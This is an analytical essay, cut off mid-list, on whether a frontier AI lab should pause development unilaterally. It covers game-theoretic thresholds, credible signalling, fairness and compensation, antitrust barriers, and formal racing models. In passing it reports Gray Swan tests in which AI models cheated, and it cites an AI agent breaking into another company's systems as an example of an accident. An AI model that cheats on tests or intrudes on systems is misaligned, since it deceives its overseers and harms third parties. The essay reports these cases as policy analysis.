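An earlier version of the idea concerned Anthropic alone. In June 2026, the company's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a system through which governments and developers could jointly decide to slow down. They admitted that a lab could easily cheat, since training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). They also warned that a unilateral slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported.

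One critic replied that this warning left out most of what a unilateral pause might achieve, and proposed that Anthropic pause for three months. The company would stop developing capabilities, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders verify this. It would also declare that there was now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and ask the other labs to stop and join the safety work.

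The critic expected this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives had both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs seemed less likely to follow, but three months would give them little time to catch up. The critic also hoped to influence governments. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model earlier in the year, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute.

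The proposal's author admitted that all this was highly speculative, and the commercial argument is the least convincing part. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models seemed to have helped the company's reputation more than it hurt sales, so the author thought a pause might also impress some investors. But customers who admire a lab for refusing to support mass surveillance can keep buying models that are as good as before, whereas a pause in improving those models would give the same customers a growing reason to leave.

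### Why a conditional promise may be no easier

Irving disputes that a conditional promise is strictly easier to obtain than a pause, even though the promise requires almost nothing of a lab at first. A lab that has promised to stop if others do must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence.

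If a rival announces that it has stopped training, the lab has to find out whether the rival has in fact stopped or is only between two training runs, and whether it will start again next month. The lab also has to guess whether its own halt would keep the rival from resuming. OpenAI didn't have to guess about any of this when it halted in August, because it was reacting to something its own model had done.

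Google DeepMind's position shows that a conditional promise can be hard to interpret. In a January 2026 interview, which Shapira plays in *Special Report*, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He answered "I think so" and added that the necessary coordination was hard. Later, when an OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that he would probably choose a coordinated slowdown, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy development replied with a meme of someone pointing a rifle at a figure in a Pause AI hat. Shapira concludes that nobody can tell whether Hassabis speaks for his company on this. Even taken literally, Hassabis's answer applies only if everyone stops, and a single lab cannot bring that about by halting.

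Irving's argument is stronger about keeping conditional promises than about making them. A chief executive can make one in an interview, and several have come close, but none has announced a halt of the kind he describes. Under his own plan, the lab would also face ambiguous evidence, because it has to decide at the end of the halt whether enough rivals have followed. But it would already have stopped training by then, whereas a lab that has made a conditional promise keeps training while it tries to interpret the evidence.

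### When the gamble is worth taking

A lab that goes first is betting that its rivals will follow. Let q be the probability that they do, g the net gain if they do, and c the loss if they do not, with both measured against carrying on as before. The expected gain from halting is

qg − (1 − q)c.

This is positive when q(c + g) > c, which gives the break-even condition

q > c / (c + g).

If g is 9 and c is 1, the threshold is 10%. A lab can therefore have good reason to halt even if it thinks its rivals probably won't.

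The condition assumes that the rivals would not have stopped anyway. If a coordinated pause had a 5% chance without the lab's halt, carrying on would be worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The lab would then need 9q − (1 − q) > 0.45, which raises the threshold for q to 14.5%.

A shorter pause lowers c, the loss from stopping alone. In the earlier example of two labs, with L at 100, each lab gets −5 if both go on and 5 if both stop, so g is 10. A lab that stops alone gets −15, so c is also 10, and the threshold is 50%. If the payoffs build up evenly over a year, a lab that resumes after three months because its rival has not joined it gets −15 for a quarter of the year and −5 for the rest, an average of −7.5. This lowers c to 2.5 and the threshold to 20%.

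| Length of the halt if the rival does not join | c | Break-even q | Rival's payoff if it waits | Rival's payoff if it joins at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8 | 8% | −3.3 | 5 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 20% | 0 | 5 |
| 6 months | 5 | 33% | 5 | 5 |
| The whole year | 10 | 50% | 15 | 5 |

The last two columns address the objection that rivals will simply wait until the pause ends. If the first lab stays stopped all year whatever happens, its rival gets 15 by going on and only 5 by joining, so it goes on. If the first lab will resume after three months, a rival that goes on gets 15 for those three months and −5 afterwards, an average of 0, so it would do better to join. In this example, the rival does better by joining than by waiting if the halt is set to last less than six months.

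The result holds only if the rival expects the first lab to resume if nobody joins and to stay stopped if somebody does. The second belief is harder to justify, because in a prisoner's dilemma the first lab would also gain by restarting once its rival had stopped. For both to stay stopped, each lab has to expect that the other would notice a restart and restart too. The example also leaves out any lasting advantage from overtaking the first lab during its halt. If that advantage were worth more than 5 to the rival, it would again prefer to wait out a three-month pause.

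### Showing sincerity by paying for it

A lab's halt can also change what its rivals believe about it. Almost any company can say that it wants everyone to slow down, including one that only wants its competitors to do so. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence analysed how education can show employers that a worker is able if less able workers find it harder to complete. A halt can similarly show that a lab is sincere if an insincere lab would not think it worth the losses.

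Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab sincerely wants a coordinated pause. If 90% of sincere labs and 80% of insincere ones would publish a statement in favour of pausing, the statement raises the rival's estimate only to about 33%. If half of sincere labs but only 5% of insincere ones would halt training for three months, a halt raises the estimate from 30% to about 81%.

A pause short enough to do the lab little harm may therefore convince nobody, so reducing c can also reduce q. On 30 November, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few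 months apart. Lifland's model gives a median setback to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two assessments differ so much partly because other research continued. Amodei himself acknowledged that smaller-scale work would make up for some of the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. But the company had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even the sceptical techtrenches.dev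 article accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Index funds were due to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss.

The delay differed from Irving's kind of pause. Amodei presented it as one of several actions demonstrating Anthropic's belief in the legislation he was proposing, and in the same essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If Anthropic is dissatisfied in January with its progress on security, it will extend the delay, whether or not its rivals have slowed down.

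Verification would make a limited pause more persuasive. In a discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant argued that a halt by a single company or country "is not credible without assurances" and would help the least responsible developers. The June proposal's invitation for outsiders to check the pause partly addresses the concern about credibility. An inspector with access to a lab's computing records could confirm that large training runs had stopped, though small experiments would be harder to detect.

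### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood addressed a similar problem during the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed a way for the United States to reduce tension with the Soviet Union when neither trusted the other. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One side announces a small conciliatory step and invites the other to respond however it chooses. The first side then carries out the step on schedule, even if the other has promised nothing.

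Osgood wanted each step to be clear enough for the opponent to verify. The side that moves first should keep taking small steps for some time even without a response, because a suspicious opponent may dismiss the first one as a trick. It should take larger risks only when the opponent reciprocates, and always keep enough weapons to retaliate if attacked, so that its survival doesn't depend on the opponent's goodwill.

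A lab could follow the same method. It might announce a one-month halt of its largest training run, let inspectors confirm it, and name several responses that would count as reciprocation, such as a similar halt or admitting inspectors. If a rival reciprocated, the lab would extend the halt to smaller experiments. If nobody did, it could try another modest step before returning to full speed. The lab would keep its staff, computing power and existing models, the equivalent of the retained weapons, so that it could resume quickly.

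Irving would begin with a much larger step, a halt to capability research across the company. Rivals would notice this more easily and find it harder to dismiss as public relations, but the lab would lose more if they ignored it. Osgood's method keeps each loss small but requires more time on steps that may look trivial, so it suits rivals who have time to build trust. If Irving is right that people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives, labs may not have time for many rounds.

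Osgood's advice to persist is also relevant to the worry that a pause with an end date exerts less pressure. A rival might need weeks to consult its board and investors, and a government might need months to draft rules. If they know that the lab will resume in March, they can put off deciding until April. It would help if the lab extended the pause in response to partial progress. It could promise to resume after three months if nothing had happened, but to continue for another three if a rival had halted a major training run or a government had opened talks.

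### Keeping staff and trying again

Researchers who leave a halted lab may strengthen its rivals. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who train frontier models have high status in their companies and knowledge that other labs want. If they expect to have no useful work during a halt, they can threaten to quit together, and managers who foresee this will be reluctant to halt. The post suggests giving staff early warning, keeping an up-to-date plan for reassigning them and offering paid leave to those who remain unhappy. A commenter adds that labs should pay people mainly in money that would keep its value during a halt, rather than in claims on future profits.

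Irving's plan partly addresses this by giving researchers product work as well as alignment work. A specialist in training large models may have little to contribute to alignment at first, but could help make existing models cheaper to run. A definite end date also helps, since few people would change jobs to avoid a three-month interruption. Still, a researcher who believes the race is about to be decided will not want to miss even three months of it.

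Some critics would rather wait, because they think that a lab can try this only once and that a pause will do more good when models are more dangerous and the case for stopping is clearer. Suppose that g is 9, c is 1, and keeping the option of a later pause is worth 2. If a failed pause now would rule out another, the lab should go first only when 9q − (1 − q) > 2, which means q must be above 30%. If the lab could still try again after failing, the condition becomes 9q + (1 − q)(2 − 1) > 2, and the threshold falls to 12.5%.

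Whether a failed pause would rule out another depends on how it ended. A lab that had promised an indefinite halt and then gave up would look weak, and its staff and investors might refuse to go through it again. A lab that resumed on the date it had announced would have kept its word and practised moving its staff and admitting inspectors. Lifland likewise thinks Anthropic's new rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a more advanced model for capability research is useful partly as practice.

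As with Plan C, though, waiting means halting when the commercial pressure to continue is greater. Progress may also speed up after a halt as labs apply what they learned during it, so powerful AI arrives later but the most dangerous period is shorter. A lab that pauses early should therefore use the time to win commitments and build safeguards that will outlast the pause.

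## Who should pay when one lab holds back

Whether a lab should hold back is a separate question from whether it should bear the whole loss. If a motorist has to swerve into a wall to avoid a drunk driver, she should swerve, but the drunk driver should pay for her car. Similarly, someone can think that a lab must halt while its rivals continue, and that the rivals or the public owe it some compensation for what it gives up.

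### Ten bystanders and ten drowning children

Philosophers often use rescue cases to discuss who should bear such losses. In one case, ten children are drowning in a lake, and ten bystanders could each save one or two of them without much danger. If the work is divided fairly, each bystander saves one child. But five bystanders walk away and the other five save one child each, which leaves five children in the water. If those who stayed go back in, they are taking up the slack, which means doing more than their fair share because others do less than theirs.

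Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that each person owes only what they would owe if everyone did their part. On this view, the five who stayed have already done their duty. David Miller largely agrees, though he thinks they still have a humanitarian obligation to go back, which nobody may force them to meet.

Anja Karnein took the other side in *Putting Fairness in its Place* (2014), and so did Stemplowska in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* (2019). Stemplowska's article is about states that shelter more refugees because others shelter few. She imagines one of ten bystanders effortlessly saving all ten children. If each person's duty stayed at one child whatever the others did, the remaining nine bystanders would still have a duty to rescue a child, with nobody left to save. She concludes that a person's duty depends on what remains to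 be done.

A defender of Murphy could answer that a person's share may shrink when others do more and still have an upper limit when they do less. Stemplowska takes a better argument against the limit from Garrett Cullity. A rescuer has the same reasons to save a second child as to save the first, since the child desperately needs help and the rescuer can easily give it. Stemplowska applies this argument only when the need is dire and the burden stays reasonable. She doubts, for example, that a lecturer has to mark the exams a colleague neglected.

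A bystander who goes back in to save a second child is still treated unfairly. If each rescue ruins $200 worth of clothes, he loses $400 and can reasonably ask one of those who left for $200. Stemplowska also considers a case in which those who left force the others back into the water. She thinks they may do this for the children's sake if they refuse to carry out the rescue themselves, and that the others may not resist. But those who left then owe compensation for both the extra rescue and the coercion. A government that could have bound every lab, but pressures the most cooperative one to halt alone, is in a similar position. The lab may owe it to the public to comply and still have a claim against the government.

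### What a lab's fair share would be

Unlike the bystanders, who did not put the children in the water, a lab creates some of the danger itself. Stemplowska sets such cases aside as matters of corrective justice, which deals with what wrongdoers owe. A lab that removes a danger it created is therefore not taking up the slack, just as the factory owner who stops poisoning the river is not. The idea of fair shares applies better to dangers that the labs create together, such as those from the pace of the whole field.

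Suppose five labs use 100 units of computing power on frontier training, divided 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10, and society can cope with only 60, so the labs have to cut 40 units between them. Equal cuts of 8 units would take a fifth of the largest lab's training and four fifths of each of the smallest labs'. Proportional cuts of 40% seem fairer, and would take 16 units from the largest lab. One could also ask for larger cuts from the labs that have caused the most danger or would be least harmed by slowing down.

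If the two labs with 20 units each refuse and the others make only their proportional cuts, the total falls by 24 units, to 76. To reach 60, the others have to cut two thirds of their training, which raises the largest lab's cut from 16 units to about 27. On Murphy's view, that lab is allowed to stop at 16. On Stemplowska's view, it may have to make the larger cut if it can bear it, but it can claim the cost of the extra 11 units from the labs that refused.

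The target can become impossible to reach if the two labs that refused replace some of what the other three give up. If they add one unit for every two given up, a complete halt by the other three brings the total down only to 70. In the lake example, this would be like the people who left pushing in another child for every two that the others saved. As replacement rises, the willing labs achieve less by giving up more, and at some point they would do more good by trying to stop the replacement.

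Rivals' conduct can also expand what a lab's duty not to cause harm requires. Stemplowska points out that one may pass a thirsty person a glass of water, but not after seeing someone poison it. Similarly, a lab may have to withhold research it could otherwise publish if it knows a careless rival will use that research to build something dangerous.

Murphy's idea of what each party would owe if all complied also helps measure a lab's loss. In the earlier example of two labs, a lab that stops alone gives up earnings of 15. It would have lost 5 in a coordinated pause, so its first-mover cost is the other 10. If anyone owes the lab compensation, 10 is a natural upper limit.

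### Charging those who benefit

H. L. A. Hart suggested one ground for such a claim in a 1955 article on natural rights. On his account, people who restrict their own freedom under shared rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that the principle binds people only if the arrangement is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits.

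The principle of fair play suits a coordinated pause. If five labs agree to stop training and one secretly continues, that lab takes advantage of the others' restraint. The principle is much harder to apply when a lab halts alone, because its rivals have no shared rules to break. Robert Nozick's objection to the principle adds to the difficulty. He imagined neighbours who run a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone for a day, and he denied that a resident who had enjoyed listening must give up a day when his turn came. A lab that halted and then demanded payment from its rivals would be treating them as the neighbours treat that resident.

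The rivals do choose to take the halted lab's customers, but companies normally owe nothing for winning customers. The lab has a better argument if it says that its rivals also had a duty to hold back and increased its loss by failing to do so. The rescuers have the same kind of claim against the people who left, and it does not depend on whether those people gained anything. But the lab would have to establish that its rivals had this duty, which they dispute.

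### Levies, liability and public money

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. This could discourage the carelessness behind ordinary accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. It deters catastrophes less well, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The money goes to the victims, so a lab that held back would not recover its costs.

A government could instead charge labs for continuing or pay them to stop. The table takes the two-lab example with a catastrophe loss of 100, adds a payment of 12 (slightly more than the first-mover cost), and shows what a lab gets by continuing and by stopping.

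| Arrangement | Rival stops: go on / stop | Rival goes on: go on / stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 15 / 5 | −5 / −15 | Both go on |
| Every lab that goes on pays the state 12 | 3 / 5 | −17 / −15 | Both stop |
| The state pays 12 to a lab that stops alone | 15 / 5 | −5 / −3 | One stops and the other goes on |
| The state pays 12 to every lab that stops | 15 / 17 | −5 / −3 | Both stop, and the state pays 24 |
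| A lab that goes on alone pays 12 to the one that stopped | 3 / 5 | −5 / −3 | Both stop, and nobody pays |

Paying only a lab that stops alone is the worst of the four schemes. It makes stopping worthwhile for one lab but leaves the other with good reason to continue, so the risk falls from 20% to 15% when it could have fallen to 5%. A levy on every lab that continues does better, but it does not compensate a lab that stops while its rival pays the levy and continues. The last scheme both deters labs from continuing and compensates a lab that stops alone.

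A levy works only on labs that the government can inspect and tax. An American levy would cover OpenAI and Google but not a Chinese lab, so American labs could still lose ground to a rival that paid nothing.

The separate case for public money is that the public gains most from the restraint. If the rest of the world would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, cutting the risk from 20% to 5% is worth 1,500 to it, far more than the 24 spent on grants. Governments already pay for restraint in other areas, as when the United States pays farmers to take environmentally sensitive land out of production. But if rivals abroad replaced all the forgone work, the public would get nothing for its money.

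Many people would object to paying firms for not endangering anyone. Few people think a town should pay a factory owner upstream to stop poisoning the river. Payment could also create danger, because a company might start a reckless project in order to be paid to cancel it. Only the lab knows what it expected to earn, so it could exaggerate its loss.

This objection succeeds where the work was too dangerous to be permissible. A lab has no claim to income it would have made from such work, even if its rivals are making that income. This is unfair, but a levy can remove the unfairness by taking away the rivals' gain, without giving the lab anything. The objection is weaker when a lab does more than its share, as in the five-lab example, or produces something that others can use. If a halted lab moves its staff to alignment research, a government could reasonably fund that research, provided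 that the lab publishes the results.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to bear a loss of this kind itself. It said it was concerned that AGI development might end in a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years.

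In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Such a promise could let a careful leader slow down for safety checks with much less fear that OpenAI would overtake it. OpenAI's investors and staff would bear the loss instead. They cannot know in advance whether they would get anything in return, because the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

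OpenAI seems to have moved away from the promise without formally withdrawing it. *Our principles* (Altman, 26 April 2026) does not repeat it. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June with the promise intact, and Altman's principles do not mention replacing the charter.

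Even if the promise stands, OpenAI could easily avoid acting on it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or say when one is close to AGI. He thinks this lack of criteria is a more basic problem than the risk that OpenAI would change them. He also sees a legal difficulty. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement that one will stop making a product, which US antitrust law might forbid.

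### Why labs cannot simply agree to share the loss

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, without considering the reasons for them. Courts normally treat agreements to limit output this way.

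A court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. It would look even worse if the labs that continued agreed to pay the one that halted, because they would be paying a competitor to produce less. Antitrust law is meant to protect customers, who bear part of the burden when all the labs slow down together, because models improve more slowly and companies have less reason to cut prices.

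The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead compares four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in *Coordinated pausing* (2023):

| Version | What each lab does | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Signs a contract with the other labs to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Considerable, because a court might condemn it per se |
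| Mutual auditor | Contracts separately with the same auditor, and pauses when any lab's model fails | Easier to defend, but one lab's failure still limits another's output |
| Legal requirement | Obeys a law that requires the pause | None |

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that commitments, duties to notify other labs and penalties for cheating make a pause effective but also legally risky, because they are all evidence of an agreement.

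Labs could argue that they were protecting the public, but a similar defence failed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the market. But a lab's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

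Antitrust law treats joint research more leniently. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 applies the rule of reason to research ventures and limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint test design and the exchange of technical benchmarks, but perhaps not a development pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Labs can therefore probably share the cost of safety research, but an agreement to share the losses from slowing down would be much riskier legally.

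### The exemptions proposed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. Felstead supported it and also suggested amending the 1993 act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, as long as the pauses were transparent, limited in time and open to review. His amendment addresses pauses more directly than the institute's bill does.

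Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower antitrust exemption in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* says it would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. An exemption limited to these subjects would help labs warn one another but would not let them agree to slow down.

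AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that Amodei had raised the possibility of antitrust waivers in a footnote to his September essay.

Officials were sceptical of the AI industry's request for an antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for large companies to keep smaller ones out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any lab with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How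 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

OpenAI said that it did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as writing that labs need not wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public more confidence in their safety. Both statements are plausible for safety standards and outside audits, but they do not show that the companies could lawfully agree on how fast to train their models.

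Antitrust specialists mostly prefer official guidance to an exemption, judging by *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert views from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Several experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would reassure labs about federal enforcement, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing over a pause.

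### A law that binds everyone

If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of danger, labs that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but the least likely to happen soon. It would also settle most of the dispute about who should pay. In the two-lab example, each lab would lose 5, its share when everyone complies, and neither would have to make up for the other's failure to do its part.

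By late 2026, both Amodei and OpenAI were asking for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan said in November that a new version would let stronger state laws stand. Such requirements would make every large lab pay for safety checks, but a lab that went further and halted its training would still do so at its own expense.

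Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in AI safety rules in both parties, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. A lab that halts before a law passes may fear having to halt again afterward. Congress could remove that fear by giving credit for early action. If the law required a six-month pause, a lab that had already halted for three months would have to stop for only three more, while its rivals stopped for six. The lab would regain much of the lead it had lost, and nobody would have to pay it for holding back. However, it would need an inspector's record to prove that the first halt took place.

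## How a lab's position relative to its rivals changes the answer

A three-month halt is a small setback for a lab that is a year ahead of its rivals, but a lab that is one month ahead would lose its lead. Asking two labs to stop together is also easier if neither gives up much more than the other. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether rivals have comparable standing, which can mean near-equal capability, comparable safeguards or comparable losses from stopping. A lab may match its rival in one of these and differ widely in the others.

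### Capability, safeguards and the cost of stopping

OpenAI and Google are close in capability, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests. Two labs with similar models and safeguards could also lose very different amounts by stopping. Google earns most of its money from advertising, which would continue during a halt. Anthropic depends on selling its models and owes large fixed payments for computing power, so a halt would strain it more.

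A lab that fears losing its place needs to know how capable its rivals are. If it claims that the world is safer with it in the race, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs. If it complains that a joint halt would be unfair, it has to compare what each lab would lose. Safeguards are probably the hardest of these to compare. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. One lab may rely on monitoring its models and another on restricting access to them, and each may think the other is careless.

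A developer's loss from stopping also depends on how much it cares about its rank. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. Suppose two countries would each gain 10 units of capability by continuing development. If one stops alone, its security falls by 10ψ, which is 12 if ψ is 1.2. If both continue, each gains 10 and loses 12, so both end up 2 worse off than if both had stopped. A stronger rivalry therefore increases both the loss from stopping alone and the benefit of stopping together.

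David Hume thought that rules of justice make sense only between parties of roughly equal power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate. Humans ought to treat them gently, he wrote, but would not strictly owe them justice. By this reasoning, a leading lab owes fair terms to a rival that could overtake it, but only gentle treatment to a start-up years behind.

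Hume's claim plausibly explains when rivals will keep a bargain, since a lab whose rivals cannot catch up has little to fear from breaking one. But it is a poor guide to whom a lab may endanger, because the public cannot retaliate against a lab either, and few people would conclude that the lab owes the public only gentle treatment.

### A leader that waits for its rival

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their answer depends heavily on which firm is ahead and by how much.

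At any moment, the state of the game consists of the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Each firm chooses its own speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time.

In this model, there is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger does not fall as the firm moves further above it. A firm that pauses above the threshold therefore remains in danger until safety catches up with its existing systems.

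Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

Each firm's profit rises with its own progress, at a rate set by α, and falls with its rival's progress, at a rate set by β. Since α is larger than β, equal progress by both firms raises both firms' profits. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. The pacing profile gives each firm a rule that depends on its position:

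- A follower races until it catches up.
- A leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. The chosen distance may be zero, in which case the leader advances along the threshold at speed g. If safety is too far behind, the leader never stops.
- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and advance with it once they reach it. If they are above it they both pause, unless they are so far above that waiting for safety would cost more than it is worth, in which case they race.

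A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value it has under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
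| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of keeping pace with safety ("pacing"). The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get if they race together, and below it they have no reason to slow down. The upper cutoff is the extra growth one firm gives up by pacing while its rival keeps racing. Above it, even a leader whose rival will never slow down gains by pacing for a while.

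Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, which lies between the resulting cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both pacing and racing are equilibria. For tied firms on the safety threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.400 times their current rate of profit, and racing forever is worth 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

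If one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind, the leader's prospects, again as multiples of its current rate of profit, are as follows.

| What the two firms do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader paces, and the follower catches up and then paces too | 0.370 |
| The leader races from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader paces, and the follower catches up and races on | 0.340 |

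If the leading lab is certain that the follower will never slow down, it should race. But the leader loses little if it slows down alone and gains much more if the follower joins it, so a chance of about 17% that the follower will slow down is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. This supports the argument for stopping first, at least for a lab with a small lead.

A large lead changes the result because a leader that waits lets its rival catch up, and the larger the lead, the more profit it loses before both firms start to pace together. With these numbers, once the lead exceeds about 0.29, racing forever is worth more to the leader than pacing immediately. A leader on the safety threshold paces regardless of the size of its lead only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

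How far the labs are above the safety threshold matters just as much. In the same example, tied firms pause if they are up to about 0.65 above it and keep racing if they are further above. Two labs that delay slowing down may therefore reach a point where neither wants to slow down, even though the danger has grown. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patience all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. Better safety research makes it easier for labs to slow down together, but each still has to expect the other to slow down.

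The leader's wait may be less safe than it looks here, because danger is assumed to depend only on how far the more capable firm is above the safe level. Under that assumption, the follower can race to catch up without adding any danger. In reality, a second dangerous lab can have accidents of its own, and a follower that races may also cut its safeguards.

### A leader that expects to win anyway

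A big lead has nearly the opposite effect in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a model of two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the advantage of the state in front.
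- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the loss from a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

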